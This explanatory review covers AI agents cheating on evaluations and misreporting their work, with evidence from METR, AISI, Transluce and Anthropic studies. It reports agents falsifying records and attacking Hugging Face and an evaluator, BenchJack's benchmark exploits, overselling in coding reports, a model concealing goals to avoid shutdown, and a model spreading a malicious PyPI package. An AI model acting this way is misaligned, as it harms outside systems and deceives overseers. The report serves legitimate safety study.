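How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds in three without cheating, fails in three without cheating, and passes four by cheating. If the four count as failures, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

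The correct score depends on how many of those four tasks the agent could have done without cheating. It is 30% if the agent could have done none of them and 70% if it could have done all four. Discarding the attempts avoids bias only if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. Agents tend to cheat more on harder tasks, so discarding these attempts probably overstates their ability. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

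Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would suggest a huge advance. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

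In studies that compare cheating with capability, the scoring rule can also bias the result. Counting successful cheats as successes inflates the measured capability of models that cheat more, while counting them as failures understates it. Measuring capability on tasks with no known shortcut would avoid much of this problem.

### An impossible task at AISI

In one of AISI's computer-security evaluations, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to pass, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leaked information, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

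The o3 examples involved software the agent could already access. Here the agent had to think of using an outside service, get code running on it, and direct that code at the evaluator's systems. The attempt failed, so the task did not falsely appear complete, but it put systems unrelated to the assigned target at risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards on its released products because it wanted to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

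METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that some agents then discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack that followed were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

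Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its hidden strings, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking into its target. But they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI's version of the test did not have one.

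The agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the grading, and falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. All the cases it found were small trials of the method, but it could not rule out subtler changes. The agents never found a general way past the imagined check during the period METR studied.

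Other agents searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for useful material. They found login credentials that users had exposed publicly and then discovered previously unknown weaknesses in the company's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data.

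The agents divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But none of this raised their scores. They could have passed on the first day by submitting the string they had already worked out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, including three from May and June. In May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI reports that the agent tried to get around the restriction through the software service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed.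 In late June, security staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

Tasks that agents could not complete honestly seem to have been an important cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR cites ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, though some of the 198 tasks may only be very hard. OpenAI also found that the agents most responsible used an unusually large amount of reasoning effort and rarely gave up.

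### What were the agents looking for?

Accounts of the motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, OpenAI similarly said that a main motive was to find solutions online. METR instead concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

METR's figures come from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new arrivals. Each agent could have several reasons.

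| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the most common reasons (97 + 89 − 100), so the disagreement is mostly about which reason mattered more to agents that had both. In METR's analysis, the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications closely, and noted that an agent might have wanted another agent's records for something other than the solution.

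METR had too much material to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify it, though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled it. It also could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. Agents that joined in the busiest hour may have had different reasons from those that started the attack.

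METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some agents refused to take part. Much of the reasoning METR published does not fit Fortune's earlier suggestion that the agents may not have thought of their actions as cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

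It is harder to say why these models went so far to pass a test, because the investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. METR reports one researcher's suggestion that the agents may have accepted assignments from strangers because they had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some settings.

### How many openings do evaluators leave?

Agents can get high scores on many tests by simpler means. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for flaws in a benchmark. BenchJack then constructs a way to score as highly as possible without doing the tasks, using only information and actions available to an agent under evaluation.

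BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used agent benchmarks, and its method earned a near-perfect score on nine of them without solving a single task. In many of the most serious flaws, the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, which let the agent change something the evaluator trusted, such as the reported test results. One such flaw can affect every task in a benchmark, so an agent that finds it does not need a new exploit for each task.

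Repairing one flaw often left others. After a single round of repairs, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues then repeated the search and repairs on those four, and within three rounds the share fell below 10% on all of them and to zero on two. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the evaluator together were much harder to fix, because they had to be redesigned.

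The audit counts exploitable flaws, not how often agents use them. BenchJack had instructions to look for these flaws, and an agent with an ordinary request might never notice them. The audit does show that a 2026 coding agent can find and use such flaws when it tries. It did not test weaker agents, so it cannot show how much of this ability is new.

The simple openings also help explain when agents turn to elaborate routes. The agents at OpenAI already had a simple route that would have passed, but they kept going because they expected a stricter check. If that check had existed, it would have correctly rejected their first solution, but it might have prompted the same efforts to get around it. A stricter evaluator can therefore reduce false passes while making the remaining attempts more dangerous, unless the agent has an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting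 that a task is broken or asking for help.

### Is this a trend?

The most dramatic cases are a selected sample, and we rarely know how many uneventful runs occurred alongside them. If an agent takes an extreme route in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 1% chance of seeing it in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 30,000. As developers run more agents, the worst known case will tend to become more extreme even if the agents stay the same.

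The Hugging Face figures illustrate this. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents took part in the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Exposure was therefore low, but propensity was high once an agent had found the group. The 90% figure does not describe a typical agent, because many of the 533 had found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

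Newer agents also have more opportunity to take unintended routes. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that the ability to run code opens up many unintended ways to solve a task. The ExploitGym agents could run code for days, shared a service with thousands of others, and had been asked to break into software. OpenAI later found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, so much of the harm depended on the test conditions. But the agents also had to be capable enough to use the opportunity. An agent that lost track of its work after an hour would have gained little from running for days, and one without advanced security skills could not have used the weaknesses it found.

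A rise in reported cases could easily come from better detection, which is another reason to distrust a simple count. CAISI's examples of cheating went unnoticed until it went back through old records with a new tool. In June 2025, METR compared two ways of detecting reward hacking on a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. Together the methods found five real cases, but one missed two of them and the other missed one.

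Scrutiny explains the more serious cases less well. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. An attack of that size in 2025 would probably have become known too, because the victim would have had reason to investigate whether or not anyone was studying reward hacking.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools became more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package exploited a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and earned a high reward. OpenAI also says that reward hacks have become more complex as its models have become more capable. This is the developer's own account,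 and it had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, but a single review of one run is less likely to be distorted by changes in scrutiny than a list of news reports.

One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can carry out a route of this kind, even if the reported cases are selected and newer agents have had more opportunity. By mid-2026, agents had extracted hidden tests, attacked an evaluator from an outside service, and combined newly discovered weaknesses to enter another company's systems. METR's examples from a year earlier include nothing comparable. The most likely explanation is that the range of routes has widened, partly because agents have become more capable. A proper test would put older models in the same environments, with the same tools and time.

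The evidence that unintended routes are becoming more harmful is stronger than the evidence that they are becoming more successful. GPT-5.6 Sol's methods could raise its score on METR's tasks, but the attempt at AISI failed and the attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing. A measure that only compared the agents' scores with the quality of their work would have missed the damage to Hugging Face.

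## Do agents say truthfully whether the task was done?

People who give an agent a long task rarely read every command it ran. They often rely on its final message alone to decide whether to accept the work. The agent that hard-coded three sorted lists might write, "The function works and all three tests pass." The tests do pass, but the function doesn't work. If the agent had written, "I hard-coded the three test cases, so other lists will fail," the code would be just as bad, but the programmer would know not to use it. A truthful report can therefore stop bad work from being accepted as good.

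### Why approval can reward work that looks right

Developers train language models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses a reward model fitted to people's judgements. As with the robot claw, people can reward only what they notice. They can also reward a model for agreeing with them, a habit that CheatBench's sycophancy score measures.

Let *q* be the share of answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that judges approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

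approval = qa + (1 − q)f

Suppose half of an agent's answers are correct, and judges approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 60%. Training could raise it to 70% by making 75% of the answers correct, or by making the wrong answers convincing enough that judges approve 60% of them. In the first case 14% of the approved answers are wrong, and in the second 43%. Both changes raise the approval rate equally, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

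*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with human judges and two models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests. The judges in both tasks earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

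For the question task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgements of this task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
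|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real accuracy hardly changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the rise. Carelessness cannot explain it either, because the judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test a judge wrote. In one example, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%, but the earlier one failed the judge's first test.

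### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found serious problems with the question task. The training software cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could not have judged whether an answer was correct. Because of these two problems, the language model could not learn to answer correctly.

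Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the training with the task-specific reward. Truncation was less severe in the programming task, where the software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and they doubt that it explains most of the effect there.

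In a reply published with the critique by Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They add that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The judges did accept more wrong answers, but the question task is poor evidence about ordinary training. It shows what can happen when neither the model nor its evaluator has the information needed to be right. The programming result is stronger evidence, because most of the descriptions were complete and the weak tests resembled what the judges did. Neither result shows how often today's agents mislead their users.

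### Overselling in real coding sessions

The main evidence from ordinary use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), in which the nonprofit research lab Transluce examined about 8,600 coding sessions for *overselling*. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supports. This counts only if an accurate statement, such as "I did not run the tests", would have been easy to make. Overselling does not require intent. A message that admits the specific gap does not count as overselling, but correcting the claim in a later message does not remove the label.

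A case counts as *severe* if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, the tool for asking the user questions broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent recorded a specific decision for each question, as if the user had made it, and saved the list for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a new link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Transluce considered this case borderline because the agent had written the link itself and successfully installed the new code.

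Some of the sessions came from Transluce's own work, and the rest came from SWE-chat, a public collection. Developers contribute to SWE-chat by installing a tool that logs their sessions on public projects (*Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild*, 2026). Transluce also counted sessions in which an agent weakened a check on its work without permission, for example by switching off a required review.

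| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening a check, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Weakening a check, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. Differences in tasks, models and users' habits could all contribute. Neither group is a random sample of coding work, so a third is not a reliable estimate of the general rate.

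### How reliable are the labels?

Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to judge each session against written rules. Transluce refined the rules by checking samples and comparing the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels, but it does not report how often the judge was wrong. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. This removes some false alarms from the severe cases but cannot find cases the judge missed. Transluce acknowledges that misleading omissions were hard to detect, because finding one can require checking the whole session.

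The judge flagged only about 6% of Transluce's own sessions, so it wrongly flagged at most that share. At a similar error rate, most of the 34.7% flagged in SWE-chat would still be correct, but the judge may make more mistakes on longer or messier sessions. The severe rate is more sensitive to errors, since wrongly flagging just 1% of sessions as severe would account for more than half of it.

A separate study of the same collection, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), used human labels for one report from each of a random set of SWE-chat sessions. Of the 435 usable reports, 37.2% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is a weaker safeguard than having both label the reports independently.

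This is close to Transluce's figure, but the two studies counted differently. Transluce counted a session if the agent oversold at any point, and a session gives an agent more chances to oversell than a single report does. If both studies had applied the same standard, Transluce's rate should be higher. Either Yang and colleagues applied a stricter standard, which is plausible because they also counted faulty technical explanations, or Transluce's judge missed some cases. Both studies still suggest that misleading reports are common in SWE-chat.

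Yang and colleagues also tested how well a model can do this kind of judging. When they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A detector built around a detailed checklist scored 93%. Transluce's judge also had detailed rules, but we can't infer its error rate from that.

Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. About 69% of the false or unsupported claims in these cases overstated the success of the task. One agent said it had fixed a database, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

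### Files the agent never opened

Checking a narrower claim takes much less judgement than assigning these labels. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and say how much they had covered. All the files would fit in each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

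By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 reviews (67.9%). The agent claimed to have read everything in 409 of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The prompts did not pressure the agents to finish or to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

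A plainly false claim does not prove that the agent lied. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent that tried to return a purchase. The researchers sent it a forged confirmation, and it declared success without checking the order. It should have checked, but it had some reason to believe the return had gone through. The same model's false report in *AgentDecept* (2026) is much harder to explain as a mistake, because the model used up its allowed requests before deleting any emails and then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

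Some agents may report success out of habit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that agents controlling simulated bodies sometimes reported success after making no progress. The experiment could not show whether they had misjudged the situation or used the report as a way to stop. The word "completed" can also be ambiguous. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) took away an agent's tools and made someone else responsible for the next step. It notes that a model might then say "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, even though the user's task was unfinished.

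### Asking agents about their own conduct

After its computer-security exercises, AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or cheated. The models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each of the five models attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of its 475 runs. If AISI asked about every such run, each model's answers cover only about 37 to 67 cases.

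Misunderstanding could explain some of the answers, because models often described an action and called it permitted. An agent that wrongly believed it was allowed to break into systems other than its target would be truthful in calling that permitted. Showing the same model the rules and the action in a fresh conversation could test this. If it recognised the action as forbidden there, misunderstanding would be a weaker explanation. METR asked o3 similar questions, and o3 said every time that its plan did not fit the user's intention.

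Misunderstanding cannot explain every case, because AISI found runs in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. But the models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it sets how much to write before each step. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its analysis of reasoning covers only three models.

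A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch some cheating, but reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is weak evidence that the agent was honest. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against such a monitor can teach it to keep misbehaving while leaving the misbehavior out of its written reasoning.

### More accurate or more persuasive?

A more capable agent finishes more of its work, so it has fewer failures to misreport. It may also be better at noticing them. But it could also write a more convincing account of work that failed. The first two effects change how often an agent's claims are true, while the third changes how often people believe the false ones.

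In Transluce's figures, more capable Claude models seem to report their work more accurately. The rate of overselling in SWE-chat was 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 40% for Sonnet 4.6, 34% for Opus 4.6 and 17% for Opus 4.7. But Transluce warns against comparing these rates, because people used the models for different tasks. The Opus 4.7 figure also comes from only 46 sessions, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 31%.

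Smyth and colleagues had every model do the same reviews, although the harness varied between developers. The table below shows six of their twelve models. Its last column combines false claims of a complete review with gaps that the agent did not mention.

| Model | Covered every file | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
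| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were about equally thorough, but Sol was far more likely to mislead when it missed something, so thoroughness does not determine how candid an agent is. Fable 5 misled in 40 of 100 reviews, compared with 62 for Sonnet 5, but much of that difference arose because Fable 5 left fewer reviews incomplete.

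An agent that declares tasks complete less often may be no more reliable when it does. In the browser tasks, which the researchers had deliberately made harder, four of six text-based agents declared completion in almost every run, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed.

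Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects. Yang and colleagues note that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems the study found. That share could rise because agents misreport more often, or because they make fewer mistakes of other kinds. The study also counted a false report only if a developer objected to it, so it would miss those that nobody noticed and find fewer if reports became more persuasive.

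None of these studies separately measures how the accuracy and persuasiveness of agents' reports change as capability rises. Transluce and Smyth and colleagues checked whether reports matched records, but not whether people believed the reports. Wen and colleagues measured belief, but they compared models before and after training that hardly changed their accuracy. To test this directly, researchers could give the same tasks to weaker and stronger agents, check every claim in their reports, and ask people with limited time which work they would accept.

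Such a test would need to report both quantities, because they can move in opposite directions. In the earlier calculation, judges approved 40% of wrong answers, and a third of the answers they approved were wrong. Suppose a stronger agent got 75% of its answers right, but wrote so persuasively that judges approved 60% of the wrong ones. Only a fifth of the approved answers would then be wrong, an improvement for the user. But the judges would catch 40% of the errors instead of 60%, so any serious error would be more likely to get through.

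## Does learning to cheat change what an agent aims at?

If training rewards a shortcut, the agent may learn something that also affects its other work. In the earlier example, a coding agent added a special line to its sorting function to pass a test that contained a typo. Suppose many of its training tests had been faulty and training had often rewarded such lines. Each line would be a reward hack, but the agent might also have learned a goal that fits everything it was rewarded for, such as satisfying whatever grades it, and might pursue that goal on tasks whose tests are sound.

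This would connect reward hacking with goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct but didn't rule out the wrong goal it learned, whereas the flawed reward in this case would have directly reinforced the wrong goal.

### Four things the agent might have learned

The same training could have at least four different effects:

- *A local habit*: the agent writes special lines when a test resembles the ones in training, and otherwise behaves as before.
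- *An aim of pleasing the grader*, or reward seeking: the agent does whatever it believes will score well.
- *A drive to finish the task*: the agent treats any obstacle, including a rule, as something to get past.
- *A shift in character*: the agent becomes more willing to lie and do harm in general, even when this has nothing to do with a score.

The table shows roughly what each predicts in three new situations.

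| | The grader rewards admitting that a task is impossible | A rule blocks the task, and the agent expects no grading | A bored user asks for something to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local habit | Cheats only if an old trick fits | Cheats only if an old trick fits | Gives ordinary advice |
| Pleasing the grader | Admits it | Hard to predict | Gives ordinary advice |
| Finishing the task | Keeps looking for a way through | Breaks the rule | Gives ordinary advice |
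| Shift in character | May lie anyway | May break the rule | May give harmful advice |

An agent could have several of these tendencies at once, or different ones in different settings.

### Training models to cheat on purpose

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, first through sycophancy and later through more sophisticated cheating. The models went on to rewrite their own reward, but less than 1% of the time. This suggests that learning small cheats can lead to more serious ones, though it rarely did in these models.

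In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a much broader change. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and fake compliance with safety rules, none of which it had been trained to do.

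In one example, when someone asked the model about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real objective was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it claimed to want to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. This behaviour looks more like a shift in character, since neither a habit of passing programming tests nor a drive to finish the assigned task explains it.

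Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, a model that learned to write insecure code and then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. One possible explanation is that the model had already learned from human writing that different kinds of wrongdoing tend to go together, so rewarding one makes the others more likely.

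Ordinary safety training removed only part of the misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' model. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts, which removed the misalignment from chat-like tests. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent, which a developer who tested only its conversation would have missed.

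Qi and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, in which they trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on environments that encourage reward hacking. According to a Japanese news report, ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, they used 80 real training environments in which Anthropic had seen reward hacking or judged it possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attack internal systems and outside companies, and alter its own reward function. Anthropic did not find comparably dangerous behaviour in the same model before this training, or in released models.

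*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the experiment, reports, however, that the model was no worse than the regular Opus on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by saying it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. That fits an aim of pleasing the grader much better than a general shift in character. The two experiments used different models, environments and tests, so we cannot tell why the misbehaviour spread further in the first.

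In September 2026, Anthropic published results from its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, which used exploits so easy that the test measured willingness instead of skill. The deliberately trained model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, and eight production models never did. The published error range for the 38% figure is about 26% to 52%, which would correspond to about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 6%.

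Even this result has two possible explanations. The instructions stated that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, so a model that cared only about its score would have reason to attack only if it expected the grader not to notice. A model with a strong drive to find the hidden answer might attack even if it expected no credit.

### Whose preferences does a model follow?

A model that pleases its grader behaves like one that does what people want, as long as the grader rewards what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

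They first used a language model to write thousands of artificial memos, news articles and papers. In one collection, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. A second collection swapped the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each collection, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. For two styles, A and B,

gap in favour of the grader = rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

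If a model used style A in 90% of programs in the first case and 20% in the second, the gap would be 70 points. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap. Changing only the grader's preference would have been less informative, because the model might reasonably assume that users shared it.

Stating the preferences in the prompt can fail because a capable model may recognise a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users were said to want. Training on documents can avoid this problem, though a future model might notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

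To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built one model to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model favoured. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, but the result makes a small gap hard to interpret.

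They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase in the grader's favour was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

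The researchers also tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader affected its honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not finish its programming task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
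| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. If the late checkpoint had mainly aimed to finish the task, it would have broken its promise in both conditions. It usually kept the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the company's leaders wanted the work done. In one record, the model planned to make the promise and then break it, writing, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." A second test, on falsifying a regulatory report, showed a similar change.

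These results also make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The late checkpoint was honest in 91% of runs in the second condition, apparently because it believed honesty would score well. Someone who saw only those runs would have thought it more honest than the early checkpoint.

To test whether models that learn to cheat pick up more than the specific cheat, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained separately. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. The artificial documents discussed programming style and never mentioned those exploits, so a model that had learned only to edit test files should have responded to them much as it did before the training. But the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi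 K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek rewards faster than Kimi K2.5.

Reward seeking could be harder to correct than the CoinRun agent's mistake. Moving the coin in training made running to the end of the level less rewarding. New training tasks might not have the same effect on a model that predicts what each grader will reward, because such a model would score well on those tasks too. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training might teach it only what the safety graders reward.

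### Models that would not stop

The same Anthropic report that gave the 38% figure examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

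Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real from only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue.

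Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with edits to see what would have stopped the model. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the malicious package, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. When told unmistakably that the target was on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

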